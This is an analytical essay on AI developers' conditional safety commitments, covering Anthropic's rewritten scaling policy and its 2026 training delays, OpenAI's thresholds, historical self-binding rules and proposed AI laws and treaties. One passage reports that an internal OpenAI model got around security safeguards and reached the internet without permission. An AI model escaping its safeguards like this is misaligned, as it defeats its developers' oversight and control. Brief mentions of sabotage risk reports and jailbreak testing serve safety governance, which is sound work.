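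On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which determines whose attempts to steal a model's weights the company must be able to resist. The earlier version did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees under a government's control. The new version also dropped the requirement for all other state-compromised insiders and for sophisticated insiders of any kind. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

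Anthropic had respectable reasons for the second change. The main danger at this level was that many ordinary users would get help with biological weapons. A universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, could lead to this more easily than theft of the weights by one of the few employees able to steal them. But a company about to apply a standard is badly placed to revise it. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have met the earlier version, so the activation is weaker evidence of good faith than it would have been under an unchanged standard. A ban on loosening the rules in the last few months before a release would remove this doubt with few drawbacks.

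With that reservation, Anthropic kept its promise. It built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and says the policy led it to do so. It put these safeguards in place at what it considered a reasonable cost and has worked on improving them since.

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a model that could use a browser and other tools by itself. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as having High capability in biology and switched on the extra safeguards. It did the same for GPT-5 in August. An if-then commitment can therefore work even when tests are inconclusive, if the developer treats doubt as a reason to act. But both companies released their models with the new protections, so these cases tested only the promise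 to add safeguards, not the promise to stop.

OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement are harder to reach than Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career assistant. OpenAI judged that neither ChatGPT agent nor GPT-5 had reached this level. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires a twofold acceleration. Two companies progressing at the same speed could therefore make opposite declarations while both following their own rules.

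GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, a rating it gave because of the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until its safeguards were adequate, but when it made the promise, it had not yet written the standard for judging them. The safeguards it released Astra with may have been good enough. But a developer that sets the standard later can choose one that suits the model it has already built.

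### Other companies that signed at Seoul

Several Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework. xAI published a draft that month and said it would revise it within three months. It missed that deadline, released its Grok 4 model in July, and published the finished framework in August.

Google had a framework but did not publish safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro until about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied. The same month, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for chemical and biological weapons, and it released the model with additional precautions.

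Most of these failures involved paperwork and deadlines, and none shows that a company knowingly released a model that posed an intolerable risk. They matter because publishing a document on time is about the easiest promise a developer can keep. Companies that ignored the deadline ended up in much the same position as those that met it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In early 2026 Anthropic was approaching a threshold that its ASL-3 safeguards did not address. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, its policy required a written case identifying the main risks from a model with harmful goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but it could not confidently rule it out, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. As with ASL-3, the company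 met a manageable requirement without waiting to be certain that it applied.

Two weeks later it rewrote the policy and removed the general promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. It gave three main reasons, some better than others.

One reason given for dropping the promise to pause was that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. But Anthropic had already dealt with ambiguity at ASL-3 by taking precautions, so ambiguity alone does not explain why a company should stop promising to pause.

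Anthropic also complained that governments had moved slowly. It had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher levels, the world would see the danger and governments would help. It acknowledged some progress, since California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks. But these laws mainly made companies describe what they were doing and did not ensure that rivals would stop if Anthropic did.

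The third reason was that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards required at the higher levels. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment, in a report on protecting model weights, that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If so, a company that had promised to pause until the safeguards were ready might have had to stop indefinitely while competitors carried on. Anthropic argued that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and that it would lose its ability to do safety research.

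This is the best of the three arguments, but it applies to almost any company's promise to stop while others continue. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and its policy already contained an escape clause for a race with a careless competitor. Anthropic therefore gave up more than the argument justified when it rewrote the policy, because it could have kept the pause as the default and used the clause if such a race began. When it published the new policy, it said this situation "has not yet arisen".

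Anthropic deserves credit for weakening the promise openly. It considered defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected the idea because it would have defeated the policy's purpose. Loose definitions would have let Anthropic appear to keep its promise, and outsiders would have found the change much harder to notice.

Besides making the competitive argument, Karnofsky rejected the idea of a single risk threshold. If danger grows gradually and the tests are vague, a rule that requires nothing below a threshold and a complete stop above it will probably stop the company at the wrong time. This argument supports duties that increase in steps, but the last step can still be a halt.

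Critics regarded the change as a broken promise. Karnofsky replied that the policy had always been open to revision, which was true of its text. Anthropic had not admitted that any model had reached a point that required a pause, so in that sense it did not break a rule in force. But the critics were right that the promise failed in its purpose. People who relied on the 2023 policy had reason to think that it would restrain the company when restraint became difficult, and Anthropic removed the most demanding part as that time approached.

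GovAI's mixed verdict fits the changes. Anthropic kept many of its procedural promises and added new ones about disclosure, but it greatly reduced the circumstances in which it must stop.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Kept: maintain or improve them |
| Safeguards not ready at a higher level | Pause, unless the escape clause applied | Pause only at the AI R&D threshold, in two situations |
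| Stronger safeguards for future models | Required whatever rivals did, with an exception | Partly company plans, partly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |
| Outside review | Expert input | A public review of heavily redacted reports on models past the AI R&D threshold |
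| Staff who raise concerns | Protection from retaliation | Kept |

The roadmap's goals are public targets rather than hard commitments, but Anthropic has met several. By April 2026 it had launched its planned research projects on unconventional ways to secure its systems and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed a harder goal in October, almost three months early. It built an automated system to look for jailbreaks and compared the results with those of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The comparison covered safeguards against biological weapons and used bounties run between April and September. Anthropic judged the result itself, but the target and date were specific enough that failure would have been embarrassing.

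The company has since both tightened and loosened the new policy. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The February version had promised the complete reports to all employees with regular clearance, but in July the company reduced this to at least 200 employees. Anthropic reasonably wanted to protect very sensitive information as it grew, but employees who can read the whole report are among the few people able to notice if the public version is misleading.

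### The threshold that Anthropic declared met

On 10 November 2026, eight and a half months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced in the third version of a securities filing that the threshold had been met. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic warned investors in the first version, from 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had occurred in the past. In the 10 November version, it also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

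The declaration was based on expected progress. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", according to the model's technical report. The two statements are compatible because a company may expect research to speed up without having a single model that meets the definition.

Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark results show how quickly a company was working some months ago, when it was training the models, so a rule triggered only by them would take effect late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast as they can a test. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

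Declaring the threshold met brought several duties into play. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic planned to do the following:

- fund and complete ambitious research on protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development in one place, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings and by trying to defeat its own tests;
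- become better than its bug-bounty participants at finding jailbreaks;
- report publicly on all of this, with a review by at least one independent expert body.

Anthropic had apparently met the fourth item before the declaration, at least for biological weapons. The policy sets no deadlines for the others, though the roadmap attaches dates to some of its goals. Anthropic also recommended that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic had excluded these kinds of attackers from ASL-3 in May 2025. But this was a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic did not commit to following it alone.

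The outside review may not have become compulsory at once. The policy requires one when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed the threshold. If only future models were expected to cross it, Anthropic could argue that no such model existed yet. The same argument could apply to its duty to publish, within 30 days, an analysis of any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Under the policy, an expected crossing can count as reaching the threshold, but these duties are tied to particular models, so it is unclear when they begin.

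The policy required a delay in only two situations. One was a clear lead over all competitors, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other was strong evidence that every competitor at or near the threshold could make a strong safety case. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. That incident would make it hard to be confident that every competitor could make such a case. On the public evidence, the declaration required Anthropic to do more security work, testing and reporting, but not to stop anything.

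Anthropic would probably have had a much harder time with the same finding under the 2025 policy, which included a general promise to pause. It might have concluded that its safeguards were adequate, used the escape clause, or decided that the threshold had not been met, but it would have had to explain any of those choices publicly. In November it could instead announce the finding in a filing and say that it was "evaluating the implications".

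This gives some support to the argument that softer consequences lead to more honest declarations. Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast. It could have defended waiting for better data, since most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July, according to Zinner. The drawback of the softer consequences was that the declaration itself restricted very little.

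### Three delays without a trigger

On 30 November, twenty days after the filing, Amodei announced restrictions that went beyond the policy. They apply at different stages of a model's life, though some headlines treated them as one.

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Staff would use the time to secure model weights and improve alignment. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

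Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment, and the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. It had delayed full internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei describing both delays as costly.

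The pause in releases shows a limit of the jailbreak goal that Anthropic had completed in October. The goal measured how well Anthropic could look for weaknesses in its classifiers, but the decision to release depends on how many remain. Even if an internal team finds more weaknesses than the bug-bounty participants do, the classifiers may still have too many.

Amodei called the training delay proactive and said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. The delay could still have been linked to the threshold. An if-then commitment should take effect before an incident, so a company that paused because its models had become more capable would also be acting proactively. OpenAI's September delay followed a specific failure. It was a sensible response, but it isn't evidence that a capability threshold can stop a company before something goes wrong.

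The better reason to doubt that Anthropic was honouring a trigger is that its policy did not require the delay. Someone who had read the policy and knew that the threshold had been met could not have predicted it. Amodei said that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and it could have kept to the lower standard without breaking any rule. The policy did say that Anthropic was free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. The delay was therefore a choice consistent with the policy, and the evidence behind the November finding may well have influenced it.

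Of these measures, the pause in releases most resembles a conditional prohibition. It follows the original rule on a smaller scale. The models became more capable, the safeguards were not good enough, and the company paused releases until they were. But there is no published standard for the classifiers, so outsiders will not know whether the condition has been met when releases resume. The training delay has an even vaguer condition, since it ends when Anthropic is satisfied. The 14-day wait is triggered by a new model that advances the frontier, but it ends on a fixed date whatever the company learns in the meantime.

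The wait is also short. Suppose Anthropic produces a new generation of models every 120 days, twice its former pace. Waiting 14 days before starting work on the next generation would lengthen the cycle to 134 days and reduce the pace to about 1.8 times the former one (2 × 120 ÷ 134). Amodei has suggested that a law might require 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumptions would reduce the pace to between about 1.3 and 1.1 times the former one. The actual slowdown would be smaller in each case, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. Fourteen days may be enough to find an obvious problem, but most of the acceleration would remain.

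A six-week delay is a more substantial concession. Amodei argued that it matters because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. A company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen something less disruptive. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, though, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to do it serious harm. Share prices move for many reasons, and the rise is weak evidence of how much the delay will eventually harm the company.

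The announcement surprised at least one close reader of the company. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that slowing the frontier was "not something they will do on their own", but a month later Anthropic was doing some of it unilaterally. This counts against the most cynical view, that a developer will never accept a delay that hurts it unless its rivals do the same. It also illustrates that the written policy had become a poor guide to Anthropic's behavior, since it led a careful reader to expect less restraint than the company showed.

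The 14-day wait was unlikely to satisfy other critics. It slightly slows recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, but does not forbid it. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because he believed that companies could build it safely. He made another conditional promise, this one triggered by the company's own opinion, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

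Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend its training delay will be more informative than the announcement was. The company could plan for the first six weeks and present them as leadership, but an extension would mean admitting that its work had fallen short while competitors gained ground. Outsiders will be better able to judge this decision than they were to judge Anthropic's actions in May 2025, when it changed its security standard and then applied it. CyberScoop reports that staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. They cannot make Anthropic extend the delay, but they may be able to tell whether the work it delayed training for is finished.

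## What makes an automatic trigger hold once it fires?

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause shortly before the promise might have stopped it. Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to promise may no longer be the best choice when the time comes to keep the promise. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a well-informed, well-meaning government has this problem.

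### Why good promises are hard to keep

One of their examples is a flood plain where the government does not want anyone to live. It can announce that it will never build levees there, and if people believe it, they will stay away. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them may cost less than letting them flood. People who foresee this build houses, and the government then builds the levees.

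Suppose living on the flood plain is worth $20 million to the residents, levees cost $50 million, and floods would destroy $80 million of property without them. Once the houses exist, it makes sense to spend $50 million to save $80 million. But the country ends up $30 million worse off than if nobody had moved there, because it has spent $50 million for a benefit of $20 million. If the residents had expected no levees, they would not have moved there and risked $80 million for that benefit.

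Kydland and Prescott put the point in general terms. Let *x* be what people do in the first period, *π* the policy in the second, and *S* the welfare of society. A government that waits until the second period to choose *π* treats *x* as fixed, although people chose *x* by guessing what *π* would be. It therefore ignores this quantity:

*(effect of expected π on x) × (effect of x on S)*

Choosing afresh each time gives the best result only if this product is zero, which would rarely be true of laws on AI. If companies expect a government to back down when a valuable model is at stake, they have less reason to build safeguards beforehand, so a promise they doubt does harm even before the government breaks it.

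A government is time-inconsistent if it gives in to the foreseeable temptation to lift a restriction that has become burdensome. Lifting a restriction because the danger proved imaginary is different, because it corrects a mistake. Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened, since the government can claim in both cases that the danger was imaginary.

The two usual remedies are to give the promiser more to lose by backing out, for example by having it stake money or its reputation, and to hand the decision to someone else. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a deviation, and procedures that made the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress might pass tax and monetary policy rules that took effect only two years later. A similar delay on repealing a conditional prohibition would let lawmakers change their minds, but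 not in time to allow the release of the model that had tempted them to repeal it.

### Two escape clauses in a naval treaty

Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty in March 1936. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but raised the limit to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington treaty had not accepted it by 1 April 1937 at the latest. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the treaty's limits, which included 35,000 tons for battleships, each party could exceed them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to notify the others and consult them for three months.

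The gun clause worked as written. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union had agreed to the 14-inch limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships, according to a U.S. State Department telegram. Japan, which had signed the Washington treaty, refused it on 27 March 1937, as the foreign secretary told Parliament (Hansard (1937)). The limit then rose, and nobody had to judge what Japan was building.

Even this clear trigger left Britain at a disadvantage. Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, before Japan had answered, so it built five ships with 14-inch guns. The United States, which had a different schedule, was able to switch to 16 inches, according to Navy General Board, a naval history site.

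The tonnage clause depended on facts that Japan kept secret. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to disclose its plans. Japan refused, arguing that its silence did not show it was building oversized ships (Papers Past's *DETAILS REFUSED*). The United States still invoked the clause, although Secretary of State Hull privately conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such a ship. He wrote that Japan's secrecy itself affected American security (Hull 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*).

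On 30 June the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The British navy minister told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the three could agree on (Hansard (1938)). The governments' suspicion about Japan was correct, since it was already building battleships of more than 60,000 tons. But they could have used the clause even if Japan had been building nothing unusual.

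Escape clauses that depend on rivals' conduct help get agreements signed. American planners distrusted Japan and disliked the 14-inch limit, and the gun clause assured them they would not be alone in keeping it. But the restraint lasts only as long as every important rival appears to comply. Suppose each of five outsiders has an independent 10 per cent chance each year of seeming to break a limit. The chance that none of them does is 59 per cent over one year (0.9^5) and 21 per cent over three (0.9^15).

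The gun clause was better designed. It named an event that everyone could observe, set a deadline, and capped the relaxed limit at 16 inches. The tonnage clause had no cap until the parties negotiated one, and Hull had not wanted any. Neither clause restored the old limit if the outsider later complied. AI developers know little about the safeguards on their rivals' unreleased models, so an escape clause based on those safeguards is likely to work more like the tonnage clause, with developers acting on suspicion rather than evidence.

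### Budget cuts that Congress could cancel

In December 1985 the US Congress tried to bind itself by passing the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a limit on the federal deficit that fell from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the year's limit by more than a set margin, usually $10 billion, the president had to make across-the-board cuts, known as a sequester, with half of them in defence. Some programmes, including Social Security pensions, were exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) quotes one of the act's sponsors as saying the aim was to "have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action".

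Under the act, two budget offices estimated the deficit. The Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit agency, then reviewed their figures and told the president how much to cut. A congressman who had voted against the act sued within hours of its signing. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress could remove could not exercise this power, because the Constitution gives Congress no direct role in carrying out the laws. The cuts were then no longer automatic, because the act's backup procedure required Congress to pass a resolution and the president to sign it.

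Congress restored the trigger in 1987 by giving control of it to the president's budget director. In the same law, it raised the deficit limit for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and the limit for 1990 from $36 billion to $100 billion, and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993. In 1990 it replaced the deficit limits with caps on annual spending and a rule that new tax and benefit laws, taken together, must not add to the deficit.

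The 1990 version had a more sensible trigger because it capped spending that Congress itself decides on, instead of the deficit, which a weak economy can widen whatever Congress does. The original targets were also easy to game. Officials measured the deficit at a single point in the year, so the government could get under the limit by delaying payments or selling assets, without changing its long-term plans.

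Congress could still cancel the cuts by passing another law. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act* reports five rounds of cuts in 16 years. The three rounds under the deficit targets initially saved between $11.7 billion and $20 billion each, but Congress later reversed some of the savings. In 2000 it passed provisions that prevented two further rounds, worth $6.8 billion and $10.5 billion. The threat of cuts may still have made Congress more careful, but we can't tell from these figures.

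### A European penalty that needed a vote

Euro members had promised to keep their deficits to 3 per cent of GDP, and a government that persistently exceeded this could eventually face fines. By 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended moving both countries to the last stage before sanctions. This required a two-thirds majority of the finance ministers, and France and Germany could each vote on the other's case, though not on their own. On 25 November the ministers fell short of that majority and put the procedure on hold.

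The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension in July 2004 because the ministers had departed from the procedure. The court did not make them approve the Commission's recommendation, and in 2005 governments made the rules more flexible. Nobody had seriously disputed that the deficits were above 3 per cent. The trigger failed because it needed the votes of governments that might exceed the limit themselves a few years later.

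In 2011 the EU reversed the voting rule for some penalties, so that a fine proposed by the Commission would take effect unless a qualified majority of governments voted against it. This made it much harder for governments to protect each other. But the Commission still had to propose the fine, so the political decision moved to that earlier stage. In 2016 the Commission recommended that Spain and Portugal pay nothing.

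### State laws that waited for a court ruling

By June 2022, thirteen US states had laws that would ban most abortions if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had established a constitutional right to abortion. The court overturned it on 24 June in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. All thirteen laws depended on essentially the same event, but they had different activation steps:

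- Kentucky, Louisiana and South Dakota had written their bans to start at once, with no further decision.
- Several states required an official to certify that the event had occurred. The attorneys general of Arkansas and Missouri did so the same day, while Mississippi's law added a ten-day wait after certification.
- Idaho, Tennessee and Texas had a 30-day wait that began when the Supreme Court issued its formal judgment. It did this on 26 July, a month after publishing its opinion, so these bans began on 25 August.

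Even this event could be dated in more than one way. North Dakota's attorney general certified the ban in June, but a state judge ruled that this was too early because the formal judgment had not yet arrived. Judges also blocked the bans in Utah and Wyoming within days of their taking effect, and briefly interrupted those in Kentucky and Louisiana.

In most of these states, the officials responsible for certification supported the bans. An opponent in the same office might have delayed certification. Kentucky's law avoided this risk by requiring no action from the governor, and it took effect even though the governor criticised it as extreme.

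Time inconsistency was not much of a problem for these laws. The legislators who passed them generally already wanted the bans, which *Roe* prevented. When *Roe* was overturned, keeping the promise gave them what they wanted and placed the direct burden on patients and clinics. The laws are therefore good evidence that a dormant prohibition can start on time, but weak evidence that people will keep a promise to restrain themselves.

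### Who pays, and who can cancel?

| Trigger | Was the event clear? | Who had to act? | Who could cancel or block it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval gun limit | Yes: Japan's answer by a deadline | Nobody | The parties together | The limit rose automatically |
| Naval tonnage limit | No: Japan's plans were secret | Any party, after consultation | The parties could agree on a smaller departure | The parties raised the limit on suspicion |
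| US deficit limits | Partly: a forecast | An official, then the president | Congress and the president | Some cuts took effect, and Congress loosened and then replaced the limits |
| EU deficit procedure | Yes: published figures | Finance ministers | The same ministers | They suspended it |
| State abortion laws | Yes, apart from the exact date | Nobody, or a state official | State legislatures and courts | Most bans took effect, and courts blocked some |

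A clear triggering event helped but was not enough. France and Germany escaped sanctions even though everyone could see their deficits, and the seabed authority missed an unmistakable deadline. Legal force was not enough either, since Congress could rewrite its own statute. Giving the decision to an outside body worked well for the state laws, because the states did not control the Supreme Court. In the American budget case, the judges found that the Comptroller General was not independent enough of Congress.

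The explanation that best fits these cases is that a trigger holds when the people it burdens cannot cancel it. Congress and the European finance ministers could cancel the restrictions they faced, but the clinics affected by the state bans and the British scientists who stopped their embryo experiments at 14 days could not. The naval gun clause differs because it loosened a restriction, so its parties had little reason to resist it. Five triggers are too few to separate this factor from others, especially since the state laws also had a clear triggering event and supporters in office.

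By this reasoning, a promise to stop is weakest as a developer's own policy, because the company that loses money from the pause can also rewrite the rule. A national law is stronger, unless the legislature comes to see the company's losses as the country's. Treaties have the same weakness as company policies, because the states that bear the losses can usually withdraw.

### Making a state's promise believable

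Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use an overwhelming military advantage from AI to threaten their survival. Without that assurance, a frightened rival might attack first. The paper is about how a state would use powerful AI, not whether it would build it, but a government that agrees to a conditional prohibition also promises now what it will do when it has much more to gain from breaking its word.

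Their simplest model compares the gain from breaking the promise, *V*, with the penalty, *m*. The state keeps its promise only if:

*m ≥ V*

A $20 billion penalty for breaking a commitment is enough when the gain from breaking it is $10 billion, but not if AI raises that gain to $200 billion. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. It also weakens reputational penalties, because a dominant state may no longer care much what others think. The government may also change, so rivals who trust today's leaders may still fear their successors.

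A cost can solve either problem only if it depends on what the state does later, so money the state has already spent does not help. If the state pays *m* whatever it does later, it gets *V − m* from breaking the promise and *−m* from keeping it, so breaking it is still better by *V*. An aggressive state would also willingly pay for an expensive gesture that kept its rivals calm until it was ready.

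One way to arrange this is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the promise is kept. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To support a capability threshold, the host could cut off access if inspectors found a forbidden training run. Chips would probably hold their value better than cash as AI became more important. But the host would gain leverage over the United States, and a powerful enough state might take the chips back by force.

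Another way is to make the penalty automatic unless others agree to stop it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a provision like this, known as "snapback". If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

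Under this rule, a deadlock produces the penalty, which reverses the procedure that protected France and Germany in 2003. The rule would also avoid the veto problem of the Biological Weapons Convention, because a permanent member of the Security Council could block only a resolution to stop the penalty. The United States or China would still have to accept such a rule, and other states would have to enforce it. Patell and Guest point out that a way to halt the penalty could let a powerful state escape it, but that having none could make a mistaken accusation disastrous.

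They acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept their most ambitious mechanisms today. Their nearer-term proposals include giving Congress a larger role in decisions to use force, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and appointing officials with a record of restraint. Each measure is weak alone, but several together would make a reversal slower and more visible. Regular diplomacy could also reassure rivals that a new government still held to the promise. None of this would satisfy a rival that suspected a secret AI programme, so the promises still depend on inspections.

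A promise does not have to be perfectly believable to be useful. In Patell and Guest's model, war costs the rival *c*, and losing its independence costs it *V_B*, which is larger. If the rival thinks that the chance of losing its independence is *q*, it prefers peace as long as:

*q × V_B < c*

Suppose that a state would lose 30 units from war and 100 from being dominated. It would attack to prevent domination if it put the chance of domination at 40 per cent, an expected loss of 40, but not if new safeguards lowered its estimate to 25 per cent, an expected loss of 25.

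The power shift problem is also a reason to set a prohibition's threshold well below the point at which AI could give one state an overwhelming advantage. Before that point, a state still needs trading partners and allies, and others can withhold chips and money from it. If a treaty first restricts a state after it has become dominant, the treaty would have to rely on penalties that the state could ignore.

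## Which conditional bans on AI have been proposed for laws and treaties?

A company can rewrite its own policy when a restriction becomes costly, so many people who favour conditional prohibitions want governments to adopt them. Some laws already impose duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold, mostly to assess and disclose risks. A developer that meets these duties can keep building.

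### Compute thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties don't forbid anyone to train or release the model. The Act comes closest to a conditional ban in letting the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine developers that refuse. The Commission decides whether to use this power by judging the particular model's risks, and the compute figure only determines which models it watches most closely.

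California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), these categories have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A developer that honestly reports a high risk may still release the model, unless its own framework forbids it.

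The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The act applies from January 2027.

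California's legislature had already passed a similar ban in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to the trigger, arguing that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because small specialised models might be just as dangerous. State legislators have now voted for a conditional ban twice, and both times the governor kept it from becoming law.

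Governments without a frontier developer have mostly been even more cautious. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings. Prohibitions covered what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A law against AI-assisted hacking, for example, punishes the hacker after the attack instead of stopping the developer beforehand, as a capability threshold would.

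### Restrictions that wait for a trigger

In a May 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called on governments to adopt policies that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones and relax if progress slowed. They did not specify the exact milestones. They also wanted governments to be ready to license developers and to halt development if a model showed worrying abilities. Until such laws existed, they said, companies should make if-then commitments detailed enough for outsiders to scrutinise. The provision for relaxing the rules needs care, because a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous even if progress slows.

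A treaty proposal from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, specifies who would decide. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty run by a network of government AI safety institutes. It would work in three steps:

1. The institutes set a threshold of training compute and revise it as algorithms improve.
2. Public bodies test every model above the threshold during its development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms check the developer's security and management.
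3. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the state where it is being built must make sure that development pauses.

The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it makes no exception for an international research laboratory. It sensibly uses compute only to filter models and the institutes' finding to trigger the ban.

The proposal is unclear about what happens when the tests are inconclusive. It requires the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which would stop a model with inconclusive results. But it orders a pause only if they determine that the model does pose such a risk, which would let the same model continue. Researchers disagree about which standard to use. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who wants tests alarming enough to persuade policymakers to intervene, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers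 to supply positive evidence of safety. Anthropic could not argue strongly from its biology tests either that the risk was unacceptable or that it was not, so the choice of standard could decide many cases.

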